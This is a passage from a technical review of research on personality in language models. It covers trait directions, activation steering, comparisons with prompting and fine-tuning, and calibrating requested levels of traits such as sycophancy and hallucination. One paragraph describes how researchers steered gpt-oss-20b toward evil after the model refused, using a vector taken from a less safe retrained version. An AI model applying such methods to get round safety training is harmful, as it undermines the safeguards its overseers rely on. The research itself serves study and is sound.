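A value of 1 means that the loadings follow the same pattern, and researchers conventionally treat two factors as the same if the value is 0.85 or more. Hunter and colleagues compared each model's factors with the consensus of the other two and found values of at least 0.92 for all three factors. The 95th percentile for random data was 0.58. The agreement is strong, although two of the three models are versions of the same Qwen model.

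The grouping only partly resembles human personality. Care for others opposes spite, as one would expect, but sycophancy groups with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness. If that holds more widely, it would help anyone who wants a warm model that doesn't flatter.

These studies disagree about the number of dimensions partly because they analyzed different populations. Lu and colleagues compared roles, Baines and colleagues compared conversations, and Hunter and colleagues compared altered versions of a model. The five groups that Contreras found in self-reports came from differences among 25 models. A dimension can appear only if the population varies along it. If every model is equally polite, comparing models won't reveal politeness as a dimension, but comparing roles probably will if some of the roles are rude.

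### Looking for the Big Five

Researchers who start from human traits need labeled examples of each. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, took 5,000 texts labeled high and 5,000 labeled low for each of the Big Five traits. They ran the texts through a model, subtracted the average activation for the low texts from the average for the high ones, and combined the results from different layers into one direction per trait. They used PCA to project the five directions onto a smaller shared space, which retained over 95 percent of what they call "inter-trait energy".

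Bhandari and colleagues conclude that personality traits occupy a shared, low-rank subspace, meaning that a few dimensions are enough to describe them all. But five directions, one for each Big Five trait, can span at most five dimensions, even in a space with thousands, so we can't infer from this result how many dimensions a model's character has. The result does suggest that the five directions overlap, as might be expected, since the Big Five are not fully independent in people either.

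Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used graded scores instead of high and low labels. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Logan Roy, and explain its answers. They then gave the model these explanations as descriptions of a character to imitate, asked it ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they fitted a linear regression:

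score = **w** · **a** + *b* + noise

Here **a** is the average activation for all characters with a given score, *b* is a constant, and the fitted weights **w** are the trait direction. Multiplying a new activation by **w** gives an estimate of the trait, so the direction is a "linear probe".

In a test on new material, the directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, most cleanly in the middle and late layers. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to these 406 characters would be. With ten items per trait, there are at most 41 possible scores and therefore at most 41 averages to fit, while each activation contains thousands of numbers. A regression with that many free weights could fit even random scores perfectly.

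These directions were nearly at right angles to each other, unlike the overlapping ones that Bhandari and colleagues describe. The difference in method may explain this. Subtracting averages captures everything that distinguishes texts high in a trait from texts low in it, including qualities that several traits share, while regression favors whatever predicts one trait's score. The scores and descriptions also both came from the model, so the directions represent the Big Five as the model characterizes them.

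Frising and Balcells also computed the directions of greatest variance without the scores, using a method closely related to PCA. At the last token of the prompt, these directions were almost at right angles to the trait directions. A search for the largest variation would therefore have missed the Big Five here, even though a probe could detect them in the same activations.

### Where optimism and skepticism fall

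Optimism and skepticism both seem to be traits of this kind. In the trait space of Lu and colleagues, neither is among the five most extreme traits at either end of the top three components in any of the three models. The closest trait that is among them is "cynical", which is at the erudite end of Qwen's third component, along with "callous" and "esoteric". But cynicism is colder than skepticism, and a model could well ask for evidence without being cynical about people.

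The factors from *Persona Cartography* come closer to matching optimism and skepticism. Tone could cover the cheerful manner of an optimistic reply, and Epistemic Caution could cover a model's doubts about its own answers. Judging by their names, neither factor covers a model's probability estimates or its willingness to challenge a user. Hunter and colleagues did not score optimism. They scored certainty, meaning how confidently a model defends its positions relative to the evidence, but left it out of the factor analysis because they consider it a reasoning style rather than a personality trait.

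Researchers can still compute a trait vector for optimism or skepticism, but it will probably point partly along several of the main components. Suppose an optimism vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the component that runs from methodical to impulsive. Moving the model 10 units along the vector would then also move it 5 units toward the impulsive end. A general loosening of the Assistant's manner might account for part of the judge's optimism score.

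### Which traits have room to rise

Someone who has found a direction for a trait also needs to know whether the model can express more of it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested this for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Of these traits, 17 matter in therapy, 19 are general ones such as optimism and sarcasm, 8 are for teaching young children and 9 are for carrying out tasks as an agent. For each trait, they computed a trait vector and added it to the model's activations at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and a judge scored the replies from 0 to 100.

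The traits were sorted by two numbers. The baseline *B* is the average score without steering. The gain Δ is the score at the greatest steering strength minus the score without steering, averaged over the layers tested.

- A trait is natural if *B* is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, so the model shows it strongly by default and steering adds little.
- A trait is steerable if *B* is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
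- A trait is intractable if *B* is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the researchers can't obtain a usable vector.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
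| Total (53) | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 52 because the model refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector. An intractable trait may still be present, since Zeng and colleagues showed that a harmful trait suppressed by safety training can remain latent in a model.

The natural traits are mostly traits developers would want. They include empathy, patience and all nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapy traits desirable, including all six natural ones. The largest gains came from qualities that post-training discourages, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

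The models differ most on the general traits. Zeng and colleagues suggest that post-training made gpt-oss-20b lean more strongly toward some dispositions and away from others, but the two models also differ in size and family. The judge for both models was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own replies.

Some labels depend on the gain cutoff. Moving it to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels in each model, while moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, strictly fits none of the three definitions, though Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable.

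A trait can also count as "natural" simply because the scale stops at 100. A trait with a baseline of 90 or more can't gain more than 10 points, so it will count as natural however strong its vector is. Replies might still become more empathetic in ways that a reader would notice, but the judge can't score them above 100.

Hunter and colleagues reduce this problem by converting each score *s* to a logit, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* = (*s* + 0.5)/101. This stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 95 to 98 adds about 0.82, almost seven times the 0.12 added by a rise from 50 to 53. The conversion helps when the judge can still distinguish replies near the top of the scale, but it can't recover differences between replies that all score 100.

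A trait's baseline score, measured without steering, determines most of the labels. Zeng and colleagues tried labeling traits from this score alone, except when the model refused to produce examples of the trait. The results matched the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The classes therefore mainly describe the default persona, and a "natural" label is weak evidence that a trait resists control.

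Steering a natural trait downward would be a better test, because a model that already scores 95 for empathy has almost no room to become more empathetic. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative strengths systematically, so their results don't show which natural traits a user could turn down.

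## Changing a trait by adding a direction to the activations

The audit by Zeng and colleagues depended on trait vectors, which they computed by comparing a model's replies that show a trait with replies that don't. In activation steering, researchers add such a vector to the model's activations while it writes new replies.

### From a description to a vector

The steps below use Zeng and colleagues' description of optimism and the sample sizes that *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives for other traits.

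1. Describe the trait. An optimistic reply "emphasizes upside and downplays risks", while a reply at the low end is realistic or aware of risks.
2. Write opposed instructions for the system prompt, five that ask for an optimistic assistant and five that ask for a realistic one.
3. Collect replies. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, ten times each, which gives 1,000 replies with the trait and 1,000 without it.
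4. Filter them with a judge. Heyman and Vandeputte discard replies that score below the midpoint for coherence. They also discard replies that were supposed to show the trait but score below the midpoint for it, and replies that were supposed to lack it but score above.
5. Average the activations. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies in each set.
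6. Subtract one average from the other:

**v** = mean(with) − mean(without)

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction should remove most of what depends on the topic, but not other differences, such as a chattier style in the optimistic replies.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies, so Zeng and colleagues computed the vector for evil in a less safe, retrained version of the model and added it to the original. The original model's average score for evil then reached about 62 out of 100.

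How well a vector steers also depends on the kind of example used to compute it. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared two kinds. In one, the model's answer to "Tell me about yourself" was a statement such as "I like to see the best in others." In the other, the model answered Yes or No when asked whether the statement described it. A simple classifier separated the Yes and No activations perfectly in every test, but separated the statement activations perfectly in under 1 percent of tests. Yet of six kinds of vector, the mean-difference vector from the statements had the strongest effect in 89.5 percent of comparisons on open-ended questions, while the mean-difference vector from the Yes and No answers did so in 1.2 percent. The Yes and No activations were probably easy to separate because they reflected the words "Yes" and "No" more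 than the trait.

### Adding the vector while the model writes

If **h** is the activation at some token and α is the coefficient, steering replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Suppose that a layer's activations consist of only two numbers, and that they average (3, 1) over the optimistic replies and (1, 2) over the realistic ones. The trait vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If the activation at the current token is (1, 1) and the coefficient is 0.5, the steered activation is

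(1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 0.5)

The later layers then receive (2, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), which changes the probabilities for the next token. The weights stay the same, so once the researcher stops adding the vector, it affects the output only through the text already written.

The researcher still has to choose which layers and tokens to add the direction to. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Blas and colleagues found that steering generally worked best in layers near the middle of the model, and that adding the vector at every token of the reply worked better than skipping some. Frising and Balcells instead added theirs in every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt.

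Coefficients from different studies are not comparable, because the effect also depends on the length of the vector. Zeng and colleagues used coefficients up to 2.5. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, first scaled each vector to a length of 1 and then needed coefficients between 100 and 250. Blas and colleagues use half the difference between the two averages as their unit, so one unit is the distance from the midpoint to either average. In the example, this is (1, −0.5), the same amount that a coefficient of 0.5 added. The unit makes layers easier to compare, but it still measures distance between activations, so a researcher who wants a particular trait score has to calibrate the coefficient.

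### From no effect to broken text

A very small coefficient may change little, because the model's most likely next tokens stay the same. As the coefficient grows, the trait score typically rises, and eventually the text breaks down, probably because the activations no longer resemble any that the later layers handled during training.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from punctuation habits to personality traits, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores usually peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence fell across the whole range and approached zero at the highest coefficients. In a separate test with a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed.

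Blas and colleagues found that the relationship between the coefficient and the trait score was usually close to linear. For each trait, they located the coefficient with the strongest effect that still left the text fluent, and tested ten equally spaced values from zero up to it. A straight line accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in trait scores in 89 percent of 130 tests. The two results are compatible, because stopping when fluency drops leaves out the falling part of the curve. The linear fits suggest, though, that the flat stretch at the start is often short or absent.

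How strongly a model can express a trait before its text becomes incoherent depends heavily on the trait. Jin and colleagues measured the highest trait score that mean-difference vectors could reach while average coherence stayed at 75 or above. In Qwen3-8B, that score was 98.7 for hallucination and 89.9 for sycophancy, but only 3.3 for evil. A vector can even reduce the trait it is supposed to increase. When Zeng and colleagues added a humor vector to gpt-oss-20b, the model's humor score fell by 27 points on average across layers. All these results are averages, and the same vector can work well on one question and poorly on another.

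### Why a negative coefficient need not give the opposite

*Persona Matters* (2026) states the general assumption that a positive coefficient on an evil vector makes a model more evil and a negative one makes it more good. On that assumption, subtracting an optimism vector should make a model pessimistic.

But the vector represents only the difference between the two sets of replies. Zeng and colleagues describe the low end of optimism as realism, so subtracting the vector moves the model toward realism. If the model is already realistic, subtracting more moves it beyond all the examples, and the method doesn't determine what it will write then.

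Pessimism may lie in a different direction from the one produced by subtracting the optimism vector. Suppose that pessimistic replies average (1, 4) in the two-number example. The step from realism to pessimism is then (1, 4) − (1, 2) = (0, 2), while subtracting the optimism vector moves the model along (−2, 1). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.45, so the subtraction moves the model partly toward pessimism but mostly in another direction. A researcher who wants pessimism is better off writing a description of pessimism and computing a separate vector.

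Experiments also find that steering toward a trait has different effects from steering away from it. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that negative coefficients suppressed a trait and produced more neutral replies. Positive coefficients amplified the trait but damaged coherence sooner and more steeply than negative ones did. Blas and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient separately for steering toward a trait and away from it.

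A negative coefficient has a clearer meaning if the examples cover both ends of the scale. Frising and Balcells fitted their extraversion direction to characters with a range of scores, so they had more reason to expect introversion when they reversed it.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Adding a vector takes more work than asking for a trait in the prompt, and it didn't produce stronger traits in the comparison by Handa and colleagues. They tried to raise each of the Big Five in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, by putting examples in the prompt, training an adapter, or adding a vector (steering). A classifier then scored the replies from 0 to 1. The table gives the increase over the model's normal score.

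| Trait | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

Steering ranked last for every trait, and it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test more than the other methods did. Openness barely changed under any method, which Handa and colleagues attribute to the model being open by default.

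In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) also found that prompting was the most effective method but hard to adjust. They measured how often open-ended replies from Llama 3.1 8B conveyed an intended emotion, such as joy or anger. With examples in the prompt, the rate was 84.6 percent for medium intensity and 87.3 percent for high, so asking for more intensity made little difference. Under steering, expression rose steadily with the coefficient. Steering with vectors added in every layer reached 92.4 percent, higher than prompting, but fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the strongest prompt.

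Blas and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that one, suspected that earlier studies had not searched widely enough for good coefficients. They tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the Big Five. Mean-difference steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of them, by 3.6 to 16.4 percent. Their score combines how far a method can raise each trait and how far it can lower it, with a maximum of 10. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, steering scored 8.5 and prompting 7.3, but in the largest Gemma, steering scored 7.5 and prompting 9.0. Combining the two methods worked best in 13 of the 14 models.

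This comparison somewhat favors steering, because Blas and colleagues searched for the best layer and coefficient for each trait and direction but used an existing prompting method as is. The model's replies were also at most 64 tokens long, so the text had little chance to deteriorate.

Whether steering beats prompting can depend on how much loss of text quality researchers accept. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting the same model scored 87.9. But across all 50 behaviors, the steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and often strayed from the question.

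Heyman and Vandeputte removed this advantage by comparing the methods at equal coherence. They adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and then averaged the scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination:

| Model | Mean-difference steering | Trained steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
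| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

At that level of coherence, mean-difference steering was far weaker than prompting. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write replies with an instruction, ran the same replies through the model without it, and took the difference in activations at each token. The instruction had changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it may change the activations too much at some tokens and too little at others.

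Their trained method imitates the uneven pattern. It computes an extra factor λ from the activation at each token:

**h**′ = **h** + αλ(**h**)**v**, where λ(**h**) = max(0, **w** · **h** + *b*)

Training sets **v**, **w** and *b* in every layer so that the steered activations match those that the instruction produces. When **w** · **h** + *b* is negative, the factor is zero, so the method doesn't change that token's activations.

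Varying the strength explains only part of the improvement. With vectors trained in every layer but a constant strength, the three models scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6, almost as high as with varying strength. Varying the strength helped more when the researchers steered in a single layer, where it raised the score in Llama 3.1 8B from 50.1 to 74.7.

Mean-difference vectors did well on the Big Five in short replies, but poorly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination when the text had to stay as coherent as prompted text. We can't infer from either result how they would compare with prompting for optimism, because none of these comparisons reports optimism separately. The clearest advantage of steering is finer control, since a researcher can change the coefficient in small steps or switch vectors halfway through a reply. Blas and colleagues switched vectors during an essay about *Finding Nemo*,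 and under a sadism vector the essay described Nemo's worried father as a "master of manipulation and control".

### What a working vector does and doesn't identify

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can produce the same behavior, so a vector that makes a model more optimistic isn't necessarily the model's internal representation of optimism. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if more than one value fits the available observations.

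For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's next-token scores is roughly

change in scores ≈ α**Jv**

The table **J** lists how much each score changes when each activation changes by one unit. If a vector **n** has no effect on the scores (**Jn** = 0), then **J**(**v** + **n**) = **Jv**, so adding **n** to the trait vector **v** makes no difference to the output.

In the two-number example, suppose that the score for "survive" rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and doesn't depend on the second. With a coefficient of 0.5, the vectors (2, −1) and (2, 5) both raise the score by 2, although they are almost at right angles to each other. Infinitely many other vectors have the same effect, so we can't identify "the" optimism vector from the scores alone.

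In a real model, every direction may have some effect. **J** also changes with the prompt, so the argument needs a direction that has no effect whatever the prompt. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions over 200 prompts. But a direction along which activations vary little may still have an effect, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved otherwise.

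They also tested the claim on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the trait vector changed trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The change may have been small because the added vector was short. In another test, an added vector as long as the trait vector changed the next-token scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as steering did.

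Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the trait vector with a random one of the same length changed the next-token scores more than adding the perpendicular vector, which had an effect 27 to 53 percent smaller. However, geometry alone would predict a difference of about 29 percent, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the trait vector, so the replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does. The difference for Qwen, 27 to 33 percent, is about what one would expect if the model ignored no directions. The difference for Llama, 32 to 53 percent, offers some support for the theory.

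The more modest conclusion, that more than one vector can work, has better support. Venkatesh and Kurapath used PCA to compute a second vector for each trait. For sentiment in Llama, this vector had a cosine similarity of −0.54 with the mean-difference vector, so the two pointed in largely opposite directions. Yet the resulting sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is persuasive only if both vectors had a substantial effect, since two vectors with no effect would also give similar scores. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that two vectors did work, with a mean-difference vector producing the intended emotion in 74.6 percent of replies and a linear-probe vector in 74.5 percent.

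Two vectors that have the same effect on the tested questions could still have different effects on others, so a researcher who replaces one with the other needs to repeat the tests. The angle between two trait vectors also doesn't reliably predict how similar their effects will be.

Any large change to the activations can disturb a model's usual style, and a judge might score the result as more optimistic. To test whether a trait vector's direction matters, a researcher can add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If the optimism vector raises the score by 25 points and random vectors raise it by 5 on average, only about 20 points depend on the vector's direction. As another control, the researcher can shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the replies before subtracting the averages. The resulting vector still comes from real replies but should contain little of the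 trait.

Zeng and colleagues ran neither control, so part of the gains they report could come from disturbing the model in general. Passing both controls would show that the direction matters, but an optimism vector that mainly made replies warmer could also pass them. The researcher would have to score warmth to detect that.

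## Requesting a stated amount of a trait

A coefficient sets the strength of steering, or how far it moves the activations, but someone who adjusts a trait usually wants a certain amount of it in the replies. The strength needed for a given amount varies by model and trait, so users could predict little about the replies from a slider marked with strengths. For a sycophancy score of 40 out of 100, Jin and colleagues arrived at a strength of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.11 in Qwen3-8B and 0.30 in Gemma 3 4B. In a later version of their control for Qwen, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination.

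### Degrees in words

The simplest way to request an amount is to describe it in the prompt. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García et al., 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*) does this. It combines 104 adjectives, each marking the low or high end of a Big Five trait, with qualifiers to make nine levels. For extraversion, level 1 is "extremely introverted", level 4 is "a bit introverted", level 7 is "extraverted" and level 9 is "extremely extraverted", along with several similar adjectives at each level. Each model answered a 300-item questionnaire at every level, once for each of 50 short biographies.

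For 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80 across the five traits. A value of 1 would mean that a higher request always gave a higher score. Rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, however, and the median scores at the two extreme levels show how much that can hide:

| Model | Extraversion, level 1 to level 9 | Rank correlation | Openness, level 1 to level 9 | Rank correlation |
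|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 to 4.90 | 0.98 | 1.12 to 4.42 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 to 4.64 | 0.97 | 1.10 to 3.38 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32 to 3.10 | 0.80 | 2.62 to 3.25 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ordered the levels of openness equally well, but the highest level scored 4.42 in one and 3.38 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. In Mistral, scores from "extremely" low to "extremely" high spanned less than one point. As with a coefficient, the same graded wording therefore produces different amounts of a trait in different models.

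These are self-descriptions, and the prompt contains adjectives for the same qualities the questionnaire asks about. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts at the nine levels. Software trained on people's posts then rated the personality in them. The rank correlation between requested and rated levels averaged 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model, so the prompt's wording also affected free text. Among other prompt methods, *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) describes prompts that specify an intensity for each Big Five trait, and *SAC* (2025) covers the sixteen traits of another human personality model.

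Graded prompts work much less well when they specify how strongly to follow an instruction instead of how much of a trait to show. *DIAL* (2026) gave models a persona such as "humorous" and added a sentence saying how strongly to follow it, on a scale where 0 meant ignoring it and 2 meant following it as strongly as possible. Between the lowest and highest levels tested, the persona score changed by at most 6.6 points out of 100 in any model. Even at the lowest level, the models expressed the persona about as strongly as they did without the added sentence.

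Part of the contrast arises because the nine levels run from one extreme of a trait to its opposite, while the extra sentence only specifies more or less of one persona. Training data may also contribute, since many texts describe someone as "a bit shy" but few show anyone following an instruction at level 0.5.

### Replacing the fixed vector with a learned flow

Jin and colleagues first trained a control that could vary a trait over a wide range, then measured how much of the trait it produced at each strength.

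Instead of a fixed vector, their control is a small neural network that computes a direction, or velocity, from the current activation **h** and a description *c* of the trait. The activation moves in that direction, and the network then computes a new velocity from the new position. The result is called a flow:

d**h**/d*t* = **v**(**h**, *t*, *c*), from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*

The flow time *T* is the strength. In practice, the movement takes three steps, each of which adds *T*/3 times the current velocity.

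Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 1), and *T* is 1.5, so each of the three steps adds half the velocity. If the network computes velocities of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the activation moves to (2, 1), then to (2.5, 1.5), and ends at (2.5, 2). Doubling *T* would not necessarily double the movement, because the first step would lead to (3, 1) instead of (2, 1), and the network might compute a different velocity there.

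The language model's own weights stay fixed during training. Jin and colleagues instructed each model to show a trait while answering questions, kept replies that scored at least 50 for that trait, and trained the network to make such replies more likely. They used 150 examples for each of seven traits, plus 200 general ones. One network per language model handles all seven traits, and the description determines which one it applies.

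During training, *T* varied at random between 0.5 and 2, but the target reply did not change with it. Training therefore gave the network no example of a score of 40 and did nothing to space the levels evenly. In Llama, the strengths for sycophancy scores of 20 and 40 were 0.21 and 0.38, below any value used in training.

The flow's main advantage is its range. With average coherence still at 75 or above, its highest scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination averaged 75.1 in Llama, 82.3 in Qwen and 86.0 in Gemma, compared with 41.9, 64.0 and 68.2 for mean-difference vectors. The flow did not score higher on every trait. In Qwen, it reached 71.5 for evil, which the mean-difference vector barely produced, but its highest score for hallucination was almost 11 points below the vector's.

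### From a measured curve to a setting

Calibration here means finding which strength produces a requested trait score. Jin and colleagues had 20 questions for each trait and set aside half for testing. On the other ten, they tried 13 strengths from 0 to 3, collected ten replies per question at each strength, and averaged the judge's scores. This produces a dose-response curve and takes 1,300 replies for one trait in one model.

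Suppose that a smaller version of this experiment gives the following averages:

| Strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10 | 30 | 28 | 70 |
| After pooling | 10 | 29 | 29 | 70 |

The drop from 30 to 28 is probably noise, but it means that a score of 29 corresponds to several strengths. Isotonic regression removes such drops by finding the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest total squared distance from the measurements. The usual algorithm looks for neighbors in the wrong order and replaces them with their average. Here it replaces both 30 and 28 with 29. If the average were lower than the value before it, the algorithm would average that value in too.

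To find the setting for a request, Jin and colleagues connect the points with straight lines and read the curve backward. A request for 50 falls between 29, at a strength of 1, and 70, at a strength of 1.5:

strength = 1 + 0.5 × (50 − 29)/(70 − 29) ≈ 1.26

If a request falls on a flat stretch of the curve, the method uses the smallest strength that reaches it, so a request for 29 gives a strength of 0.5. Requests below 10 or above 70 count as unreachable.

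Pooling assumes that more strength never lowers the true average of the trait. That assumption can fail where steering begins to ruin the text. If the true averages at successive strengths were 10, 40, 80 and 60, pooling would turn the last two into 70. A request for 70 would then select a strength that produces 80, and a request for 75 would count as unreachable even though the control can produce it.

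### How close the results came

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of the seven traits, for a total of 28 requests per model. After choosing a setting for each request, they kept it fixed and collected ten replies to each of the ten test questions. Using separate questions for the test matters because a curve can fit the questions that produced it and still be wrong for others. The error is the distance between the requested score and the average score on the test questions.

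| Model | Reachable requests | Average error | 95% interval for the error | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 5.5 to 11.1 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 4.1 to 8.7 | 13 of 28 |

Gemma has the lowest error, but that figure covers only half of the requests. Many requests for low levels failed because the researchers tested no negative strengths, which meant they could not lower a trait below the model's normal score. Optimism, for example, had only one reachable level in each model.

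Sycophancy in Qwen was one of the best cases, with results of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 and an average error of about 3.6 points. Hallucination in the same model was less accurate. A request for 60 gave 55.6, and a request for 80 gave only 61.3. Still, in all three models, a higher request gave a higher average for every trait with more than one reachable level.

Some of the errors may come from steep curves. In Llama, raising the strength from 0.38 to 0.54 increased the sycophancy score from 27.6 to 65.4. The strengths on the measured curve were 0.25 apart, so a straight line between two of them could easily be wrong by 10 points. A request for a score of 40 came out 12.4 points too low. More measurements in the steep part would probably reduce these errors.

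With an error of about 6 points, output requested at 40 is distinguishable from output requested at 60, but not from output requested at 45. That is precise enough for an experiment that compares low, medium and high sycophancy, but much less precise than a slider with 100 positions would suggest.

Calibration doesn't require a flow, since Jin and colleagues applied the same procedure to ordinary mean-difference steering in Qwen. They made four requests for each of three traits. The ordinary vectors could reach 9 of the 12 requests, with an average error of 8.2 points and an average coherence of 76.5. An updated flow reached 11, with an average error of 6.2 points and an average coherence of 86.3. The two average errors cover different sets of requests, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

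### Averages and single replies

A request for 40 sets the average score over many questions and replies, but a user sees one reply at a time, and its score can be far from 40. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user told Llama that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. The sample replies at requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80 scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3 for sycophancy. When Llama answered a question about an invented Leonardo painting, the hallucination scores for the same four requests were 0.7, 0.0, 29.7 and 99.8.

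The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to read, so they don't show how common such jumps are. The examples do suggest that changing the strength sometimes affects how often a model flatters or invents things more than the degree to which it does so. Someone who wanted mild agreement in every reply might get extreme flattery in some and none in the rest. Reporting the spread of scores at each level, as well as the average, would reveal the problem.

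Another approach is to check each reply before the user sees it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested this for reading difficulty. With a single prompt, 68 to 79 percent of texts missed the requested difficulty band. A loop that measured each text and had the model revise it met the target in 92.5 to 98.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, after fewer than two edits on average. For a trait such as sycophancy, a judge would have to score each reply, so the loop could be no more precise than those individual scores. The loop would also make every reply slower and more expensive.

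The models' replies in Jin and colleagues' study were at most 256 tokens long, or about 190 English words, and each answered a single question. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a setting that averages 40 in a first reply still averages 40 after a long conversation.

A calibration also goes out of date. When Jin and colleagues trained the flow for Qwen further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They didn't test 1.49 on the new flow, but 1.18 already gave a score of 80.6, so a user who kept the old setting would presumably have got more than 80.6 instead of 60. Recalibrating took 390 replies per trait. Changing the language model would probably require the same work, and so would changing the judge, since the units are that judge's points.

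### Requests with less measurement

Setting up a scale takes fewer measurements when a trait's score rises in a nearly straight line with steering strength. If the trait scores 20 without steering and 80 at the highest usable strength, half that strength should give about 50. Blas and colleagues make such a scale easier to set up by measuring strength in units of half the distance between the average activations for the two ends of a trait. They point out that a search in steps of length 1 would be hopeless if the best setting lay 60,000 steps away. In their units, the best strength for raising openness in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma was 8.

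These "semantically calibrated" units are still not trait scores. Most of the measured curves were close to straight, but a straight line accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in only about 48 percent of tests. For a trait that rises by 60 points, a line that accounts for 95 percent of the variation is typically off by about 4 points, and one that accounts for 85 percent is off by about 8. These errors are similar in size to those in Jin and colleagues' tests, but new questions would add further error.

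The method in *DIAL* avoids measuring individual traits altogether. It defines a level by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction, such as a description of a persona:

*p*_α(token) ∝ *p*_without(token)^(1 − α) × *p*_with(token)^α

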